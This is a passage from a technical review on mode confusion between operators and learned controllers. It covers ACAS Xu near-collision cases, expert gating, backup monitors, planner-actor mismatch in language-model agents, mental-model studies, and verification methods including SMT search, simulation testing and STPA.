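The selection model has no variable for where the aircraft ends up, so it misses the most serious surprises. Bak and Tran looked for these by working backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They assumed perfect sensors, another aircraft that flies straight, and advisories that take effect immediately. Even so, they usually found a failure in less than a minute.

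In one case, a slower aircraft has already moved out of the path of another approaching from behind almost ten times as fast. When they are about nine nautical miles apart, the controller advises the slower aircraft to make a weak right turn, and repeats this advisory for 47 seconds. The turn takes the slower aircraft back into the other's path, and 54 seconds after the first advisory they are about 250 feet apart. A display reading "weak right" would have been correct during those 47 seconds, since the aircraft was turning weakly right. But it would not have distinguished this turn, which caused the collision, from a weak right turn that prevents one.

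Behaviour can also change sharply where no declared variable marks a border. In a 159-second run, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right at second 142, and a pilot would see no reason for the reversal. At that moment the other aircraft passes directly behind, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the near-collision.

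Ordinary simulation rarely finds such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07.

### Gates that blend their experts

The rule that selects an ACAS Xu network is fixed in advance, but training can also produce the rule. In 1993 Cacciatore and Nowlan, in *Mixtures of Controllers for Jump Linear and Non-Linear Plants*, trained several controllers, or experts, together with a gate. The gate is another network that gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the overall command is

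*u* = *g*₁*u*₁ + *g*₂*u*₂ + …

where *g*₁ is the weight of the first expert and *u*₁ is its command.

In one test, a ship had to intercept an object that moved in a straight line but flee from it when it wandered at random. The modes were the object's two kinds of motion, which the gate had to infer from the object's speed. A gate that treated each moment separately often could not classify the motion clearly, so it mixed the two experts' commands. If one expert calls for a turn of 10 degrees to the left and the other for 10 degrees to the right, equal weights send the ship straight ahead, which neither expert calls for. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ship turns 2 degrees to the left. A display that named the expert with the larger weight would then be a poor guide to what the ship was doing.

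When the gate also received its own previous weights, it could combine evidence over time. It then selected experts more sharply, and the ship followed its intended course much better. But a gate trained on objects that seldom changed their behaviour was slow to respond when one did. For a while after a change, a display could correctly show which expert was in control even though the object had already switched to its other behaviour.

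An analyst can use the gate's choice as a state if the controller picks one expert at a time, or if one weight is always close to 1. Many large networks now pick only a few experts for each input, but they often make a separate choice in each of many layers. Picking two of eight experts in each of 24 layers allows 28²⁴ combinations, about 5 × 10³⁴. These choices are discrete, but there are far too many for an operator to track, and the designers usually don't give each expert a particular job.

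### Switching to a backup

Some designs let a learned controller act only while a simpler backup controller could still prevent an accident. A monitor checks this at every step and hands control to the backup just before it would be too late. An engineer writes both the monitor and the backup, so an analyst can model them the same way as an autopilot.

Take the obstacle policy again, which steers at 0.5*y*, and add a backup that moves the vehicle to the right at a steady 0.5 metres per second. The vehicle travels forward at 10 metres per second and needs an offset of 1.5 metres at the obstacle. From a distance *d*, the backup can therefore save it if

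*y* + 0.05*d* ≥ 1.5

The monitor switches when the two sides are equal. A vehicle that starts 40 metres away and 0.1 metres to the right would collide under the policy alone. The backup takes over after 1.4 seconds, and the vehicle just clears the obstacle.

Suppose the operator nudges the vehicle 0.1 metres to the left. At the start this does no harm, because the backup takes over after 1 second instead of 1.4. After the switch there is no margin left, so the same nudge reduces the final offset to 1.4 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle. As in the MD-88 case, the machine changes modes by itself, and an action that was harmless a moment earlier becomes dangerous. An analyst can find this fault from the monitor and the backup alone, whatever the policy has learned.

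Other backups make the declared mode irrelevant to the operator. Christensen and colleagues built one, called a safety net, for VerticalCAS and a simplified horizontal system. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had reported that VerticalCAS networks matched the original table's advisory 94.9% of the time. A safety net checks a network at every point in the table and stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program looks for a stored advisory first and runs the network only if there isn't one.

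The best networks handled at least 97% of the points. The controller has two declared modes, "stored advisory" and "network", but a pilot doesn't need to know which is active, because both agree with the original table. This agreement is guaranteed only at the points in the table, not for readings between them. It also doesn't show that the table's advisories always prevent a collision.

### Naming a subtask

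In another design, a high-level policy names a subtask and a low-level policy carries it out. Some vision-language-action models work like this. π0.5, for instance, can first write a short subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then generate the arm movements for it. The name is an input that is supposed to guide the movement, though it may fail to do so. In Emergent Neural Automaton Policies, by contrast, a language model named the states afterwards.

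*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem in language-model agents. A planner names a sub-goal and an actor chooses the moves. The agents played Sokoban, in which they push boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, in which they move through rooms with doors, keys and obstacles. At each handover, the planner and actor each filled in a short form describing the same picture, without seeing the other's form. The entries included the number of boxes and the contents of the neighbouring cells. A program recorded a mismatch if any entry differed.

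| Planner and actor | Mismatches with images | Mismatches with text | Sub-goals pursued, with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus-5 in both roles | 26.5% | 9.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol in both roles | 41.6% | 2.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra | 61.9% | 9.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

An actor can pursue the right sub-goal and still take the wrong action. In one Sokoban game, the plan was to push right and then up. The actor misjudged the position of a box by one column and pushed right twice, which made the puzzle unsolvable. Among runs in which the actor pursued every sub-goal, 82.9% contained at least one mismatch.

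That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a run can contain many handovers. At Opus-5's mismatch rate of 26.5% per handover, six independent handovers would include at least one mismatch 84% of the time. Some of the disagreement is also random. When Opus-5 described the same image repeatedly, its answers differed 26% of the time as planner and 29% as actor. The planner's and actor's answers differed from each other 50% of the time, so the difference in roles also adds disagreement.

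A controlled test gives stronger evidence that a sub-goal's name doesn't determine behaviour. Li and colleagues gave actors impossible sub-goals, for which the correct response was to return control to the planner. GPT-5.6-sol did this in 0.4% of its responses. When the same image and sub-goal came with a correct description of the relevant facts, it did so in 94.5%. A description with random entries didn't help, so the improvement came from the facts, not the extra text.

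These results carry over to physical controllers only in part. The agents make discrete moves in simple games, and the planner is another language model, not a human operator. The mismatches concern what is in a picture, whereas mode confusion concerns what the system will do next. Li and colleagues also treat the forms as imperfect evidence of how an agent understands the game. A language model judged whether the actor pursued each sub-goal, and it was told to count attempts even if they failed or rested on a misreading. A robot's low-level policy often cannot fill in such a form, so a similar misunderstanding would be harder to detect.

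### What remains inside each learned part

Classical analysis can treat all of these designs as state machines whose learned parts may do anything that the surrounding software permits.

| Design | What the declared logic settles | What depends on training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS | Which network runs, and which advisories the software forbids | When the advisory changes, and whether a turn leads away from danger |
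| Gate with several experts | Which expert is in control, if there is only one at a time | When the gate switches, and what each expert or mixture does |
| Monitor and backup | When the backup takes over, and what it then does | What the learned controller does before that |
| Named subtask | Which subtask is current | Whether and how the low-level policy carries it out |

Rushby could leave out how the MD-88 flies in ALT HLD because other engineers had made sure it stays level. An analyst needs a similar guarantee about the network to treat "weak right" the same way. Bak and Tran obtained one for a version of ACAS Xu that rounds its readings before running the networks. Under idealized assumptions, they proved that this version avoids near-collisions if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

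The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and they found a near-collision in the original system at 964. A pilot would see the same advisory, "weak right", at 964 feet per second as at 1,100. To rely on the guarantee, the pilot would also have to know that it depends on speed, just as the airliner's pilot needs to know whether a go-around is still safe during the flare.

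## Comparing a learned policy with an operator's expectations

A pilot who assumes that "weak right" is equally safe at every speed has a wrong mental model of ACAS Xu. An analyst could expose the error by comparing that model with the networks, but must first find out what pilots assume. For a conventional autopilot, the training manual is a good place to start. Rushby (2016), in *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, suggests extracting a state machine from the training material and then simplifying it to reflect how, according to Denis Javaux, people forget rules they rarely use and merge rules that resemble each other.

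A learned controller usually has no such manual, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Even clear instructions may not change what people expect. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a study of driving automation, Victor and colleagues report that 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking straight at the car or bag in their path. They crashed despite reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it.

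### Where a mental model can come from

An analyst can ask operators to describe the controller. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) sorted people's descriptions of a game-playing agent into 18 categories. The agent had a fault that came from how it had learned, which the researchers labelled "paranoia". Only eight participants pointed it out, and all eight had seen a display of the agent's rewards. Operators' descriptions therefore depend partly on what the interface has shown them.

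Another method is to test operators' predictions. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), participants watched an agent, then predicted its next action in four new situations by choosing one of three actions or "I don't know". Including "I don't know" is useful because, under failures refinement, operators who know what they don't know are not confused. But the next action is rarely what an operator most needs to predict. For the MD-88, better questions would be "Will it level off?" and "Will it still level off if you turn the wheel now?"

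An analyst can also try to predict what people would conclude from watching the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two accounts of how people predict an agent's actions. In one, people infer the agent's goal and then predict what would achieve it. In the other, they recall the most similar situation they have seen and expect the same action. The researchers showed 147 people examples of an agent's behaviour, either in a grid world or in a simulated HIV treatment, and asked them to predict its other actions. The researchers concluded that people reason differently in different contexts.

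In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) found that most people who explained their predictions of a robot's behavior reasoned about its goals. She taught 39 people how two robots move around small grids and asked 25 of them to explain their predictions. Fifteen reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and two mainly copied earlier examples. The others mostly restated the task or commented on how confident they felt. However, the lessons were built around the robots' rewards, which may have encouraged people to think in those terms.

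Published test results can also shape expectations. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and showed them real results for household robots. Success rates and descriptions of failures both made people feel better able to judge the robot, and success rates had the larger effect. But an operator can learn from an 80% success rate only how often the robot fails, not when. A description such as "grasps the can and then halts" is more useful for divergence analysis because it identifies an outcome the operator might not expect.

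If none of this information is available, the analyst can start with expectations that any competent operator would have. For example, Rushby says pilots should be able to predict whether their actions will make the aircraft climb or descend. He adds that many cockpit systems produce surprises even when judged against a model this basic.

### Beliefs with probabilities

Operators differ, and the same operator may be right on one occasion and wrong on another. Janssen, Boyle and colleagues (2019), in *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, represent this with probabilities. In their main example, a car can be in manual control, cruise control, or adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car ahead. If the car is in mode *i*, it will be in mode *j* at the next step with probability *a*ᵢⱼ, and the driver believes it is in mode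 *k* with probability *b*ᵢₖ. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1:

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = 1,  Σₖ *b*ᵢₖ = 1

The driver is confused whenever *k* differs from *i*. A "miss" occurs when the driver wrongly believes the automation is handling something, and a "false alarm" when the driver wrongly believes they have to act. Suppose ordinary cruise control is on for 30% of a journey, and for 2% of that time the driver believes it is adaptive. Then for 0.6% of the journey, neither the driver nor the car is controlling the distance to the car ahead.

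In a standard hidden Markov model, the driver's belief depends only on the current mode, so a driver who was wrong a second ago is no more likely to be wrong now than any other driver in the same mode. This is unrealistic because confusion tends to last. Dividing the modes further can correct this. In a Tesla Model S, one pull of a lever starts adaptive cruise control, and two quick pulls also start automatic steering. If the car registers only one of two pulls, the driver may believe that it is steering itself. Janssen and colleagues treat this situation as a separate mode from adaptive cruise control that the driver intended. The car behaves identically in both and only the driver's belief differs, so under the behavioural definition they are one mode.

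The framework can have up to 2(*N* + 1)² connections for *N* modes plus one for anything unknown. For three modes that is 32, which the researchers cut to 16 by leaving out the unknown mode and unlikely beliefs. They had no measured probabilities for the connections. To measure them for a learned controller, someone would first need a list of its modes or operating regimes.

### Tilting the cup

Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining In-distribution States*, asked people what they expected of a real learned policy. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to carry a cup without spilling. Eighteen participants watched the arm carry a cup of beads to three places. Each participant then used it for a different job, rotating its wrist to pour beads evenly into five containers as it moved along the row. Tilting the cup put the policy in situations that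 participants had never seen it handle.

Each participant tried three versions of the controller:

- The unaltered policy tended to move away from the containers when the wrist turned.
- The stopping version halted the arm whenever beads were spilling.
- IODA (Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions) checked whether the current state was unlike those in recordings of normal carrying. If it was, IODA gave the policy the most similar recorded state instead, so the arm carried on much as if the cup were upright.

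IODA assumes that people in a new situation expect the robot to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen. Let *W*(*s*) be the next state that the user expects from state *s*, and *T* the state that actually follows. The aim is to find a familiar state *s*′ for which

*d*(*W*(*s*), *T*(*s*, *u* ∘ π(*s*))) ≥ *d*(*W*(*s*), *T*(*s*, *u* ∘ π(*s*′)))

where *u* is the user's part of the action, π is the policy and *d* measures distance. In other words, acting as if in *s*′ should bring the result at least as close to what the user expects. Nobody knows *W*, so IODA simply picks the nearest recorded state.

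Participants rated IODA closest to their expectations and poured most accurately with it. The evidence that it beat the unaltered policy was very strong, with Bayes factors above 10,000 for both measures. (A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none.) The evidence that it beat the stopping version was weaker, with factors of about 7 for expectations and 3 for pouring. Across the study, people who said the robot had met their expectations also tended to pour well. But they gave these ratings after pouring, so pouring well may have made the robot seem more predictable.

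The stopping version also helps to compare the two accounts of how people predict. Someone who had inferred that the robot was trying not to spill should have expected it to react to a tilted cup, while someone who predicted from memory should have expected it to keep moving. IODA's small lead therefore gives some support to the memory account, in contrast to Narayan's result. However, the participants knew what they wanted the arm to do, and may just have hoped that it would do it.

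IODA prevents surprises by changing the controller to fit the mental model, which could be dangerous if the ignored difference is important. For example, if the cup held hot coffee and tipped by accident, the arm would continue along its path.

### Modes in the operator's head

None of these studies tested whether people divide a learned policy's behaviour into modes. Narayan's participants often talked about trade-offs, such as whether a detour was worth the extra distance, and these are matters of degree. But many participants in the cup study reported "figuring out" the stopping version, which has two distinct ways of behaving. People may learn modes when a policy's behaviour changes sharply, and otherwise think in terms of degree.

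An analyst can make the comparison whether or not operators think in trade-offs. A pilot who thinks in trade-offs still expects the aircraft either to level off or not to, and the analyst can write that prediction as a state. Keeping the mental model up to date is harder, because an operator's expectations can change during use. In a one-minute trial, five of the 18 participants discovered that the unaltered policy would move back across the containers if they waited until near the end to tilt the cup.

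Retraining can make an experienced operator's knowledge wrong. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (2021), a pilot study, describes a participant who learned how an agent's warnings related to an approaching hazard and then began to gamble on how much time was left. An update that changed the timing of the warnings would make such gambles much riskier.

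One precaution is to treat the old policy as the mental model of its experienced operators and compare the new policy with it. Nayyar and colleagues (2022) take a related approach in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*. They start with a known model of an agent that has since changed, and use a small number of observations to work out what the agent can do now. So far they have done this for deterministic, fully observable settings.

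### Checking an extracted state machine

An analyst who has written down the operator's mental model can compare it with the policy in several ways. The obstacle policy is simple enough that the analyst can try them all. The operator's button shifts the vehicle 0.3 metres to the right when it is 40 metres from the obstacle. Suppose the operator believes that pressing the button never turns a miss into a collision.

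The method closest to Rushby's is to give a model checker two state machines, one for the vehicle and one for the operator's beliefs. When the vehicle's states are the five regimes calculated earlier, the model checker finds a divergence after one press for vehicles 0.2 to 0.5 metres to the left. Because these regimes are exact, the divergence is real. Finding no divergence would have proved the operator's belief correct.

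A machine extracted from recordings gives much less certainty. A divergence from the mental model may come from the extraction rather than the policy, so the analyst has to replay the same events on the original policy. The divergence is real if the policy behaves as the machine did; otherwise, the extraction was wrong.

A comparison that finds no mismatch is harder to check because it leaves nothing to replay, and a machine extracted from incomplete recordings may contain the same mistake as the operator's expectations. Even if the machine closely matches the policy at each step, the result applies to the policy only if someone has proved that the two behave identically, or that the machine includes everything the policy can do, as a complete grid does.

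### Loose relations and the A320

Rushby and three colleagues developed a method that needs neither exact equations nor a finite list of states. *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates it on an older version of the Airbus A320's speed protection. In a mode called V/S FPA, the autopilot descends at an angle set by the pilots, even if this makes the aircraft fly faster than the speed they chose. If the speed exceeds a safe maximum, the autopilot switches by itself to a descent mode (OP DES) if the altitude set on the control panel is below the aircraft, or to a full-thrust climb mode (OP CLB) if that altitude is above it.

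During an approach, pilots usually set the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. An aircraft that is below this altitude and slightly too fast can therefore start climbing steeply while its pilots are trying to land. The Airbus A310 had a similar system, and the problem occurred on Tarom Flight 381 near Paris in September 1994. The crew disconnected the autopilot but left the autothrottle on, which kept the thrust high. They also set the trim fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled.

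Rushby's MD-88 model compared the pilot's beliefs with the state of the autopilot and left out the aircraft's motion. Bass and colleagues accept this as a valid objection to the earlier work. Pilots often don't know the autopilot's state, so what surprises them is the behaviour of the aircraft, which they can see on the instruments and feel. The new model therefore raises an alarm when

mental mode = descend and altitude′ − altitude > 90

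where altitude′ is the altitude at the next step. This matters for learned controllers because the condition doesn't mention the autopilot's mode. An analyst could replace the autopilot with a neural network and keep the same alarm.

The model still has to include the aircraft's motion. Instead of differential equations, it uses loose relations such as "if the nose is up, the aircraft gets higher", and allows any motion that satisfies them. The search then uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. To look for a surprise within *k* steps, the solver tries to satisfy

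*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬(*P*(*s*₀) ∧ … ∧ *P*(*s*ₖ))

Here *I* describes the possible starting states, *T* the permitted steps, and *P* the absence of an alarm. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Any solution is a sequence of states that leads to a surprise. Altitude and speed can take any value within their ranges, so the analyst doesn't have to divide them into bands.

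The solver found a surprise in a fraction of a second, but it was absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step and later fell to zero, because none of the relations ruled this out. Bass and colleagues then limited changes in airspeed to 10 per step and tied the altitude more closely to the aircraft's pitch. With 3,291 feet set on the control panel, the next search produced this sequence:

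| Event | Airspeed | Maximum speed | Altitude (feet) | Autopilot mode | Pilots expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 200 | 400 | 3,000 | other | level flight |
| Pilots select a descent | 201 | 400 | 2,989 | V/S FPA | descent |
| Pilots extend the flaps | 200 | 180 | 2,988 | V/S FPA | descent |
| Autopilot changes mode | 201 | 180 | 2,989 | OP CLB | descent |
| Autopilot raises the nose | 200 | 180 | 2,990 | OP CLB | descent |
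| Aircraft climbs | 190 | 180 | 3,291 | OP CLB | descent |

Extending the flaps lowers the maximum speed, so the aircraft now exceeds it without having accelerated. The last step is still unrealistic, because the relations set no upper limit on the climb and the aircraft climbs 301 feet with its nose a fiftieth of a degree up. Rushby reports that his group later reproduced the scenario in a flight simulation. The case shows that the method can recover a real surprise, but the group knew about the problem from the start, so it doesn't show that the method would have predicted it. Airbus has since changed the speed protection so that the aircraft stays in V/S FPA and adjusts its angle to remain below the maximum speed.

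For a learned controller, the relations have to describe the network as well as the aircraft. Suppose the analyst of the obstacle policy knows only that the vehicle never moves towards the centre line. The solver then reports that a vehicle 1 metre to the left could collide after the button press, because it might stay at 0.7 metres all the way. The vehicle would actually pass more than 5 metres from the centre.

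A stronger relation, that the offset at least doubles every two seconds, removes this false alarm. This relation proves that the press is harmless for any vehicle that starts at least 0.675 metres to the left. The true limit is 0.5 metres, so false alarms remain for vehicles that start between 0.5 and 0.675 metres to the left.

The analyst can prove the doubling relation by showing that the network always steers away from the centre at a speed of at least 0.35 times the offset. This property concerns a single calculation by the network, so a program can check it without following the vehicle through a whole run, where reachability calculations become difficult. Bass and colleagues assert their relations without proof. That is reasonable for the effect of pitch on altitude, apart from exceptions such as downdrafts, but few people could safely assert such a relation about a trained network.

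A divergence found by this method may be a false alarm until someone reproduces it with the real policy. If the method finds no divergence, this proves that the chosen mental model does not diverge within the number of steps searched, provided that every relation is true. The A320 search covered at most 20 steps, but a technique called k-induction can sometimes extend such a proof to runs of any length.

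### Searching in simulation

An analyst can also run the real policy in a simulator, with the operator's mental model running alongside it as a monitor. The monitor receives the same events, predicts the outcome, and raises an alarm if the prediction is wrong. This avoids the need to extract a state machine or find suitable relations.

Researchers already use similar programs to compare learned agents with each other. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), one agent acts, and at each step the program checks what a second agent would have done in the same state. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses this method. When the two agents choose different actions, the program follows each agent separately for a set number of steps, records where they end up, and returns control to the first agent. Following both matters for mode confusion because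 different actions can lead to the same outcome. To adapt the method, an analyst would replace the second agent with the mental model and insert the operator's possible actions at many moments.

Random runs can easily miss rare disagreements, so some programs steer the search towards them. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a second agent, the "challenger", on recordings of the agent being tested. Their program, DELTA, then makes small changes to the starting state and looks for cases in which the challenger earns more reward. It keeps starting states that lead to unusual behaviour or large differences, and alters them further. Over five simulated tasks, DELTA found an average of 2,518 such cases per task. Any difference in reward counted, however small, so many of the cases might not matter to an operator. An analyst looking for mode confusion would count only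 differences in outcome.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) looks for dangerous states instead. Its program searches for a way to complete a task, records the states where it had to backtrack, and tests the agent near them. These states would be good places to insert an operator's action. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024) combines the comparison of agents with automata learning, the family of methods that includes L*. None of these programs has yet used an operator's mental model as the second agent.

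Simulation can run the real policy rather than an approximation of it, so a divergence found this way is the policy's actual behavior in the simulator, although the simulator may misrepresent the physical world. If a guided search finds no divergence, the analyst learns little about the runs it didn't try. Independent random runs let the analyst put an upper limit on the divergence rate. If a divergence occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 independent runs without a divergence, an analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

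That may not be low enough. About 17 of the 1.5 million random ACAS Xu encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude were near-collisions, so a sample of 3,000 would have had a 97% chance of including none of them.

The bound also holds only for the distribution of runs that the analyst tested. Suppose the obstacle vehicle's starting positions are spread evenly up to 10 metres to either side, and the operator presses the button in one run in a hundred. The press then causes a collision in 0.015% of runs, and 3,000 runs have a 64% chance of including no such collision. If, in service, the obstacle vehicle nearly always starts 0.2 to 0.5 metres to the left, the collision rate is close to 1%, ten times the bound.

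### Hazard analysis without an executable model

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Leveson's group, needs no executable model. Analysts use diagrams and tables, so they can start before anyone has trained a network. Thomas (2018) recommends it for finding problems early, "before simulators or detailed models are available". In STPA, every controller, human or automatic, has a "process model" of the thing it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Mode confusion arises when the operator's process model is wrong.

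Basnight (2025), in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, applied the method to aircraft that can hover like helicopters and cruise like aeroplanes. Pilots trained on one type or the other may bring different mental models to the same cockpit. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back.
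3. List the control actions that would be unsafe and the circumstances in which they would be.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, including through a pilot's wrong belief.

For the tiltrotor, some of the unsafe actions involve changing the control mode or engaging automatic control of the rotors' tilt. The analysis produces a list of design recommendations. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to mode confusion, using the Boeing 777's autopilot as its example.

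The method would work well on the obstacle vehicle with a backup controller. An analyst could list "the operator nudges the vehicle left after the backup has taken over" as an unsafe action. One reason the operator might do this is not knowing that the backup is active, and the remedy would be to display the switch to the backup or block the nudge.

STPA would not show that the button is dangerous only between 0.2 and 0.5 metres to the left, or that an ACAS Xu network reverses its advice when another aircraft passes directly behind, because those facts depend on the trained networks. A scenario from STPA is also a hypothesis until someone tests it, and an empty list means only that the analysts did not think of any scenarios. The scenarios are still a good source of beliefs for the monitor and of operator actions to insert into the simulation, especially for a new controller that has no operators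 to interview.
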